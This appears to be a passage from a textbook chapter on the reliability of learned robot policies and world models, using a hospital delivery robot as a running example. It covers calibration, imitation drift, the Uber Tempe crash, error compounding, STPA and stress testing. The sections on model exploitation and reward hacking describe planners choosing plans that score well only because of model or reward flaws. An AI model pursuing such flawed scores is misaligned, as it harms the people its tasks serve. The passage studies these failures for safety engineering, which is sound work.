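A more common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of ordinary examples. If the constant is 2, the laundry cage's score drops from 10 to 5, and the classifier is still 99.3% confident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the method on models that classify satellite images. Under cloud cover, one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Averaging several models helped only partly,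 though *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites an earlier large study in which such averages performed well under shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that larger models with more training data tend to be better calibrated. The degree of overconfidence therefore varies, and a hospital would have to measure it under the changes it expects, since results on ordinary images are a poor guide to it.

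A robot policy's confidence can be uninformative even when conditions have not changed. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. OpenVLA failed 42 of 100 simulated test runs. Its confidence was lower in a randomly chosen failed run than in a randomly chosen successful one about 45% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Retraining on examples of success and failure raised this figure to 73%, but average successes fell from 58 to 55.

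### How an imitation policy drifts

An imitation policy learns to copy what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Suppose a porter steers the hospital robot down a corridor a few hundred times, always near the middle. The learned policy then steers slightly too far left, and the robot ends up closer to the wall than the porter ever went. The recordings don't show how to steer from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the robot closer still. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, describe a similar pattern in robot arms, where each step can look competent while the risk builds up. (A world model that predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions can go astray in much the same way.)

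Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Then

$$\text{policy's total cost} \le \text{demonstrator's total cost} + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the upper bound on the extra cost is 10. If each error added one step's cost and didn't lead to more errors, the extra cost would average 0.1.

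The hundredfold difference comes from assuming that the robot never recovers. An error rate of 0.001 per step gives 0.1 errors per trip. In the worst case, they all happen at the first step, so one trip in ten goes wrong from the start and incurs the full penalty of 100, for an average of 10. If the errors are spread evenly along the trip, the average without recovery is about 4.9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to get back on track. A robot that usually drifts back to the middle of the corridor would do far better than the bound.

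More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track it could fall off. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because most were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, the character often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of what to do when already touching one.

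Their repair, called DAgger, collects corrections in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The bound on the extra cost also improves to $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the extra cost of the 100-step trip is at most 0.3.

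The drawback is that a partly trained policy has to drive. This is harmless in a racing game, but a hospital would need a simulator, an empty corridor or a person ready to take over.

Drift can be less severe than the original bound suggests, depending on the task and the training method. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action, can reduce the growth of error with task length from quadratic to linear. This requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a type of policy that could in principle copy that behaviour exactly. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse.

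Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for continuous actions, which can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. Even in a system where disturbances die out on their own, a smooth policy without randomness can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The two results are compatible because a policy that picks one of ten actions can match the demonstrator exactly most of the time, whereas a learned steering angle is nearly always slightly off. The exponential growth is also a worst case, and it did not occur with the simulated walker, even though its actions were continuous.

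Simchowitz and colleagues also found that it helps to commit to a short sequence of actions at a time and to use demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. The hospital could easily add such demonstrations by having the porter start some runs too close to the wall.

### Moving the camera, the lights and the objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that had learned a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as picking up a can of soup. The tests changed one thing at a time: the camera's position, the lighting, the layout of objects, the arm's starting pose, the background, the image quality or the wording of the instruction. Success rates for four of the models, in percent, were as follows.

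| Policy | Nothing changed | Camera | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The first column alone gives a buyer little reason to prefer one policy to another, but when the camera was moved, the best policy succeeded about 14 times as often as the worst.

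Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. They turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees in some variants, but in others they moved it up to twice as far away or swung it widely around the scene. The camera column therefore doesn't show what would happen if a cleaner knocked the camera slightly, so a hospital would have to test that separately.

The follow-up experiments are more worrying because they suggest that some policies had learned the wrong thing. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to several of them, but moving the target object caused a large drop in success, as if they had memorised where it usually stood. When the researchers changed the requested object from the soup to the tomato sauce, the policies still tended to reach for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. One policy did nearly as well on some tasks with no instruction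 at all. This goes unnoticed in ordinary tests because the memorised action is the right one.

Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark's standard rules allow a policy to train only on the unchanged tasks and give it one attempt at each variant. Scores have risen since, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own policy scores 87.8% overall, but 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than 2 percentage points when lighting, background or image quality changes, but drops to 9.8% when the camera moves.

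Training on varied data can make a policy much more robust to some changes. Fei and colleagues retrained a policy on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions. It then succeeded 92.8% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 55.6% for the baseline version, but only 30.3% of the time with a changed starting pose. The same program generated the extra data and the test variants, so the gain mainly shows that training can prepare a policy for changes someone has anticipated. In tests of one policy, pairs of changes also reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict.

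All these results come from simulation. They are good evidence that a high score under fixed conditions is a poor predictor of performance when conditions change, but weaker evidence of how often a particular robot would fail in a real building.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no marked crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

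| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
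| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. A few seconds of her steady movement across the road would have shown where she was going, but the software kept discarding the record of it.

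The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but even that label might not have been enough. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's movement, and only if it had labelled them a pedestrian continuously.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The human operator was supposed to step in, but the software gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator was looking down. After the delay, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so by design it sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit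 her.

Removing the delay alone would not have let the car stop in time. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far away roughly 2.3 seconds before impact. Because its predictions were wrong, the software detected the emergency about a second too late. Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have reduced the impact speed.

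The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

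This crash was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from marked crossings. Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so this is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual cases.

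The hospital robot could make the same mistake with a patient pushing an empty wheelchair if its software alternates between the labels "pedestrian" and "wheelchair". The software should keep the object's track when the label changes, and a monitor could slow the robot when an object's label changes several times within a few seconds.

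## How planning magnifies a model's errors

A learned model that is only slightly wrong can still lead a planner to choose a very bad plan. When the planner predicts many steps ahead, each prediction starts from the one before, so errors accumulate as the plan gets longer. Errors also bias the choice between plans. A planner that keeps the highest-scoring of many plans tends to keep one whose score is too high, and this problem gets worse as it compares more plans.

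### How errors accumulate over a plan

The *simulation lemma*, a basic result about planning with an imperfect model, limits how far the model's estimate of a plan's value can be from the truth. Let $e$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, for any state and action. If a door is open 90% of the time and the model predicts 91%, it misplaces 1% of the probability there. Suppose also that each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly.

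The starting state is known, so the first reward is correct. After one step the model has misplaced at most a share $e$ of the probability, after two steps at most $2e$, and so on. The predicted reward at each step can be wrong by no more than the share misplaced so far. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the estimate is therefore wrong by at most

$$e\,\big(0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (H-1)\big) = \frac{H(H-1)e}{2}$$

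With $e = 0.01$, the estimate can be off by up to 0.45 out of a possible 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, and by up to 12.25 out of 50 at a horizon of 50. Making the plan five times as long makes this limit about 27 times as large.

This sum counts some errors twice. It adds another 1% at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced, so beyond 201 steps the limit is higher than the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of it, which gives a limit of

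$$H - \frac{1-(1-e)^H}{e}$$

| Horizon | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma, $e = 0.01$ | Tighter limit, $e = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 10.50 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,247.50 | 400.66 |

The tighter limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because some models have errors exactly that large. Suppose the hospital robot earns one point for each step it keeps moving, and a worn wheel has a 1% chance per step of jamming for the rest of the trip. A model that ignores the risk of jamming predicts 50 points over 50 steps, but the true average is 39.5.

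Both limits apply to the difference between a plan's score in the model and the same plan's score in reality. Planning is riskier because the planner picks the plan that scores best in the model. The model's score may be too high for that plan and too low for the plan that is really best, so Lobel and Parr note that the loss can be up to twice the limit. At 50 steps, that is up to 21 points out of 50.

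These results are hard to use mainly because $e$ is the largest error anywhere, and a test set gives only an average. A model can be excellent on average and completely wrong about one doorway. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version that uses the average error over the situations a plan actually leads to. This condition is much easier to meet, but the hospital would have to know the model's errors wherever the next plan might take the robot, and its test data may not cover those places.

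### Training on the wrong measure of error

World models are often said to accumulate errors especially badly, which Jiang finds puzzling. In the simulation lemma, the error as a share of the largest possible value grows only linearly with the horizon, and almost every method that learns from single steps does at least as badly, including methods with no world model.

His possible explanation is that the usual training doesn't make $e$ small. The theory assumes that a model gives a probability to every possible next state, and that training raises the probability of the one that actually occurred. Many practical models instead predict a single next state and are trained to reduce the squared distance between that prediction and the real next state.

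Suppose people reaching a T-junction turn left or right equally often, and a second later they are one metre to the left or right of the centre. A model that always predicts "left" has an average squared error of 2, because half its predictions are two metres out. A model that predicts the centre has an error of 1, so training on squared error favours it. But the centre is up against the far wall, where nobody walks, so by the lemma's measure this model has the largest possible error, $e = 1$. Its next prediction then starts from a position that never appears in the recordings.

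Predicting a single state can go wrong even when chance plays no part. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie in which models of raw pixels easily produced images that the real system could never show, and errors often accumulated severely afterward. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the problem the explanation accounts for.

A small distance between the predicted and actual states is good enough when nearby states have similar values. If the value of the robot's position changes by at most $L$ points per metre, then an error of $d$ metres changes the predicted value by at most $Ld$. $L$ is small in a wide corridor and large at the edge of a lift door, so the hospital should measure errors near doors and lifts separately. It could also count how often the model predicts a person inside a wall.

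Jiang shows that scoring the model on rewards instead of positions can give a wrong model a better score than the true one, even with unlimited data. This kind of training is best known from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari by planning with a learned model. In a hospital version of Jiang's example, one of two lifts is out of service each morning, at random, and a notice says which. The training data come from a robot that ignored the notice and chose a lift at random. It received a reward of 1 if it reached the ward and 0 otherwise.

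The true model samples a morning at random, so it predicts the wrong lift working half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. A false model in which either lift gives half a reward always predicts 0.5, and its error is only 0.25. Training therefore selects the false model, which values the best plan (read the notice, then take the working lift) at 0.5 when it is worth 1. This happens because the world involves chance. Jiang finds that in a world without chance, this training eventually succeeds but may need an enormous amount of data.

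### Why the winning plan's score is too high

Suppose a planner scores 100 plans that are all equally good, and each score contains an independent random error that averages zero. For any plan chosen in advance, the score is right on average. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest score, and the highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, if the errors follow a bell curve. The chosen plan therefore looks much better than it is. With 10 plans the excess is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with the hospital robot's 2,000 it would be about 3.4. (The real figure is probably lower, because neighbouring paths share many of their errors.)

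This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*, after the title of a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Picking the option with the highest score is enough to cause it, even without an adversary or a flaw in the search.

When all the plans are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen plan does worse than predicted. The harm is greater when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans use familiar corridors and are truly worth 10 points each, and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 cut through a newly opened atrium where the model has little data. They are truly worth only 7 points each, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest predicted score is about 12.5 among the familiar plans and about 14.7 among the atrium plans. The planner picks an atrium plan about 77%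 of the time, even though each one is worth 3 points less than any familiar plan.

More search makes this worse. With 1,000 plans in the same proportions, the best-looking atrium plan scores about 19.5 and the best-looking familiar one about 13.2, so the planner almost always goes through the atrium. Searching more futures remedied several of the planning failures described earlier, but it helps only to the extent that the scores are accurate.

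Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss the problem because they average the error over all kinds of plans, while the robot carries out only the plans the planner ranks highest. A better test is to record the predicted result of each plan the robot follows and compare it with what happened. If the results are repeatedly worse than predicted, a likely cause is that the planner is selecting plans the model overrates.

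### When a model ranks plans in the wrong order

The atrium is an example of *model exploitation*, in which a planner chooses a worse plan because errors in its model make that plan look better. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a much more serious case, in which a robotaxi's software failed to account for a pedestrian trapped under the car, and the car drove on, dragging the person.

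*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first is strictly better in reality and the second is strictly better in the model. The definition depends only on how the policies are ranked. If two routes are really worth 10 and 8, a model that scores them 5 and 3 has large errors but still ranks the better route first, while a model that scores them 9 and 9.5 has smaller errors but ranks the worse route first. A model is exploitable if any such pair exists, even though a planner might never come across it.

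The paper's main theorem is that every imperfect model is exploitable on a large enough set of policies, unless the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or all the policies are equally good in reality or in the model. A set is large enough if it contains some policy that chooses among its actions at random, along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's.

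The theorem rules out a model that is merely coarse, meaning one that treats some policies as equal when one is really better but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A model that doesn't rank all policies correctly must therefore rank some worse policy above a better one.

The proof is based on which small changes to a policy improve it. If policies are points on a map, the value might rise fastest to the north in reality but to the north-east in the model. A small step east and slightly south then raises the value in the model but lowers it in reality, so the model ranks the policies at the start and end of the step in the wrong order. Such a step is impossible only if the two directions agree everywhere, and in that case the model ranks every policy correctly.

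The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a robot that always knows its state. The hospital robot doesn't exactly meet either condition, because its position is continuous and it can't always see the nurses. These differences probably don't make it harder for a planner to exploit the model's errors.

A more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't give the size of the mistake. The paper shows that wrongly ordered pairs exist even among policies within a small margin of the best. But if every policy in the set is within 0.1 points of the best, choosing the wrong one lowers the score by at most 0.1 points. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt any claim that a learned model has no exploitable errors, but it gives very little information about how often a particular robot will come to harm.

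### Whether a short list of plans is safe

The theorem doesn't apply when the robot can choose only from a short, finite list of plans, but the paper found no general guarantee that this restriction makes the robot safe.

In *reward hacking*, by comparison, the flaw is in the reward, not in the model of the world. An earlier theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022) shows that for almost any finite list of policies, some imperfect reward is still safe to use, meaning it never reverses the policies' true order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions don't guarantee a safe imperfect model.

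The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one state. The first policy is best and the second is worst wherever the actions lead, so every model ranks the three alike. No model in this example can therefore meet the paper's requirement of ranking the policies differently from reality without reversing any pair, but no model is exploitable either. The example disproves the general guarantee but does not show that short lists of policies are dangerous.

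A short list of plans can be safe if their true values are far apart. If the model's estimate for every plan is within 1 point of the truth, it can't rank two plans in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than 2 points. A hospital that offers its robot three routes with widely different values could check this by driving each one many times, but it couldn't do so for the 2,000 new paths the robot samples each time it replans.

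### How far ahead it is safe to plan

If small mistakes are acceptable, some guarantees return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a wrongly ordered pair only if each policy beats the other by more than $\varepsilon$, one in reality and the other in the model. No such pair exists as long as the horizon is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

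where $e$ is again the largest share of misplaced probability and rewards are between 0 and 1. The horizon here is an effective one, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, so a discount factor of 0.95 counts as 20 steps.

With an error of $e = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to a quarter of that, 0.0025, extends the horizon only to 21 steps. For the hospital robot's 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the tolerance would have to be about 3.2 points out of a possible 20.

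The formula gives a worst case, and real mistakes can be much smaller. The paper has two small examples with very inaccurate models and a largest possible value of 10. In these, the formula's limits were 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest actual mistakes were 0.66 and 4.35.

The guarantee is also of little use for the kind of model Jiang describes. A model that predicts one exact position is nearly always off by at least a few millimetres, which makes $e$ equal to 1. With a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is then only 2 steps. The formula is more useful for showing how accuracy, tolerance and horizon trade off than for setting a robot's horizon.

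### Exploitation in experiments

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a planner relying on an impossible prediction. They trained a neural network, entirely inside a fixed world model, to improve plans step by step. At each step, the network received the plan's predicted score and the direction in which small changes would raise it. In one test task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it down somewhere else.

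In the failed runs, one of the two world models predicted a successful pick-up even when the gripper missed, with the cube attaching to the arm anyway. Better search could not have fixed this, because a plan that missed the cube could look as good as one that grasped it.

They then ran the trained planner in the simulator, added its runs to the training data, and retrained first the world model and then the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the world model that had imagined the grasps, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. Doing nothing scores 56% on this task, so the raw success rates overstate what the planners contributed. As a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing, the scores rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with the first model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the second.

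The first gain is three or four tasks out of 150 and could be partly luck. The second is more convincing, though it took two rounds of retraining. Sommer and Schilling report far fewer imagined grasps after retraining, but they can't yet predict when the problem will return.

Their experiments also show that a plan's score can mislead even when the predictions are good. In a simulated building with two rooms, an agent had to go through a doorway to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. Many planners score a plan by how close its predicted end is to the goal in the model's internal coordinates, which can make a spot just across the wall from the goal look close to it. On the longer trips, replacing this score with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining raised a standard planner's success rate from 13% to 73% with one world model. It made little difference with the other world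 model (52% and 49%), so the score was not the only obstacle.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation of model errors and found little sign of it. Their planner takes a few plans suggested by a learned policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted reward. They compared predicted and actual rewards on one task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, with a horizon of 15 steps, and the differences were small.

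They suggest that this is probably because the horizon was short and the planner replanned at every step. They did not test this by repeating the comparison with longer horizons, although longer horizons sometimes worsened performance in other experiments. Comparing only 5 plans may also have helped, because the best of 5 equally good plans looks about 1.2 standard deviations too good, compared with about 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Results from one pendulum are limited evidence about other tasks, and the model may still sometimes rank two plans in the wrong order even though the average gap is small.

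### What each remedy gives up

Short plans limit how much error accumulates, but the robot needs some estimate of what happens after the plan ends. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, worked out how the two kinds of error affect a planner that looks a few steps ahead and then relies on stored values. The loss from errors in updating those values shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. For a 20-step task with errors of 0.1, the eventual loss is at most 4 points when the planner looks one step ahead and at most 0.8 when it looks five steps ahead.

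However, shortening the plan doesn't reduce the loss from an inaccurate model, which depends on the length of the whole task. Their planner uses the same model to calculate the stored values, so those values contain the model's errors too. Shortening the hospital robot's plans will therefore help most if the estimate of the remaining journey comes from another source, such as the recorded times of past trips. Even then, the robot can no longer foresee anything unusual beyond the shorter horizon.

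Another remedy is to penalize plans whose predicted outcome is uncertain, for example because several copies of the model are run and their predictions differ. In the atrium example, subtracting two standard deviations from every score cuts the share of wrong choices from about 77% to 4%. But if one route through the atrium were an excellent shortcut, truly worth 15 points, a planner using the same penalty would pass it over about 86% of the time.

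Spieler and Behnke measured this drawback when they added a penalty to two existing planners. On eight tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, one planner's average score fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a target, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The other planner's score also fell sharply on that task, but it rose on five of the other seven. A penalty can therefore seem harmless on most tasks but severely reduce performance on one, and an average over tasks can hide either result. These figures come from only three training runs per planner.

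Retraining on failures corrects the model itself, so the planner doesn't have to become more cautious, but the system has to fail first. Sommer and Schilling collected 3,600 runs in each round, which is easy in a simulator. At 40 trips a day, the hospital robot would need three months to make that many. The new model will also have errors, and the retrained planner may choose plans that rely on them, so the hospital would have to repeat its tests after every round.

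Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people to correct the model. A person compares two sequences of events generated by the model and picks the more realistic one, and training then makes that sequence more probable under the model. The person has to be asked about realism because a question about performance could reinforce the model's errors. If one simulated robot reaches the goal quickly by passing through a wall, someone asked which robot did better may well choose that one.

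The method mostly collects comparisons about situations where the model is unsure. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 about randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In a box-pushing puzzle, the targeted comparisons improved the model, but the random ones made it worse. At ten seconds each, 1,600 comparisons would take a person about four and a half hours. The method is much better suited to repairing a model than to training one from scratch, which took about a million comparisons to match training on 1,000 recorded steps.

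A program with access to the true outcome made every comparison in these experiments, so the comparisons were free of human error and fatigue. People can easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but they would probably miss a braking distance that is 10% too short. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's predictions but did not test whether a planner then chose better plans.

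A shorter plan would not have helped much with the imagined grasp, because the model goes wrong in the single step when the gripper closes. A penalty would have helped only if the copies of the model disagreed about that step, but copies trained on the same successful demonstrations might all predict a grasp. Running the planner and watching it miss did expose the error, and a person looking at the imagined sequence would probably have noticed it too.

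## Finding the conditions for failure before deployment

Before the robot starts carrying samples, the hospital can write down the assumptions behind the robot's planning shortcuts and learned models, and work out what would make each assumption false.

### The failure table

A *failure table* has one row for each assumption. For each row, the team asks what would break the assumption, what sign would appear, how soon harm would follow and what the robot should then do. Here are four rows for the hospital robot.

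| Assumption | What would break it | Sign | Lead time | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than five metres ahead should change the route | A locked door eight metres down a side corridor | The robot enters the same corridor twice in one trip | Several minutes, before the samples are late | Mark the corridor as closed and take another route |
| People move like those in the recordings | A porter pushing an empty bed at 2 metres per second | The bed is repeatedly further along than predicted | About 1 second | Slow down and move to the wall |
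| The plan uses current positions | A crowded lobby that slows the planner | Time stamps show data more than 0.4 seconds old | Under 1 second if someone is close | Slow down, and stop if the laser scan shows an obstacle |
| Reaching the laboratory means the samples arrived | A tube stuck in the compartment | The laboratory has not scanned the tube 10 minutes after the robot arrives | Up to 50 minutes, for a sample that keeps for an hour | Ask a porter to check the compartment |

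The lead time shows whether a monitor can help. In the second row, the robot moves at 1 metre per second towards the bed, so the gap closes at 3 metres per second. If the robot first detects the bed 9 metres away, they meet in 3 seconds. The monitor might need 1 second of tracking to detect that the prediction is wrong, and moving to the wall takes another, which leaves 1 second to spare. But if the bed comes round a corner 5 metres away, they meet in 1.7 seconds, before the robot can reach the wall. The hospital then has to prevent the situation, for example by making the robot slow down before every blind corner.

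Listing assumptions instead of events helps cover events that nobody predicted. Hospital staff may not think of children driving to surgery in toy cars, but a toy car breaks the assumption in the second row and produces the same sign as the bed. The list can only include assumptions that someone has noticed, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to write down.

Designers need to plan the fallback as carefully as the warning sign that triggers it. In May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its robotaxis over how they responded to flooded roads. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car on a faster road might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

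### Accidents in which no part is broken

Checking assumptions one at a time can miss failures that arise from how parts interact. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find these failures. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands, receives feedback, and keeps an internal model of whatever it controls. An accident can happen because that model is wrong, even if every component works as designed.

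The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, such as an injury or a ruined sample, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a robot blocking an emergency route.
2. Draw the control loops, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. The drawing includes people and other machines, such as the dispatcher, the porters and the lift.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to leave it out, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or continue it too long.
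4. Work out how each of these could come about.

Take the robot's command to stop. Leaving it out in front of a patient is an obvious hazard, but the third step also asks when stopping itself is dangerous. Suppose the robot is halfway into a lift when a passenger moves towards the door. The robot stops, because its rules forbid it to come any closer to a person. The lift holds its doors open, because its sensor detects something in the doorway. The passenger can't get out past the robot, so all three wait, and the hospital has lost its only working lift. Testing the robot and the lift separately would find nothing wrong with either. The repair is a new rule that the robot enters only when it has a clear path all the way in, and backs out if that changes. (Waymo's cars blocked streets in a similar way when they stopped during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.)

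Waymo's school-bus recall is a real case of this kind. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove on to get out of its way. The features had caused no known problem of this kind before that release.

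The hazard came from combining an older feature, giving way to buses, which is sensible, with a new prediction method that may well have been better on average. In STPA's terms, the car ended its stop too soon because its model of the situation was wrong. An analyst who asked in advance what could make the car end a stop for a school bus too soon might have found the older feature, though this is much easier to see afterwards.

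STPA gives no probabilities, so a team can end up with hundreds of scenarios and little idea of which to deal with first. It also depends on drawing the right loops, so if the lift is missing from the diagram, the analysis won't find the deadlock.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable ways to fail. The team puts the robot's actual software into a simulator and lets a second program control everything that would normally be left to chance. For the hospital robot, it works like this:

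1. The team defines a failure, such as touching a person while moving.
2. It lists the *disturbances* that can vary, such as changes in people's walking speed, camera errors and planning delays, and gives each a probability.
3. At every time step, the search program chooses the disturbances, and the simulator works out how the robot responds.
4. The program receives a reward that is higher for more probable disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the robot missed the person.
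5. It repeats this over many runs and learns which disturbances raise the reward.

If $x_t$ stands for the disturbances at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the state of the simulation, the score for a run of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \text{penalty if no failure occurred}$$

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest score is the most probable path to a failure, as long as the penalty is large enough.

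Suppose the robot could hit someone in two ways. In one, a walker suddenly lunges sideways, which has a probability of one in a million and a score of −13.8. In the other, the planner is late (1 in 20), a porter speeds up (1 in 10) and the camera misses the bed for a moment (1 in 50). If these are independent, the combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a score of −9.2, so the search ranks it higher. An engineer might never think of it, because each part is harmless alone. Random simulation would need 10,000 runs on average to produce it once. The search can find it much sooner by building on near misses, which is why the penalty depends on distance.

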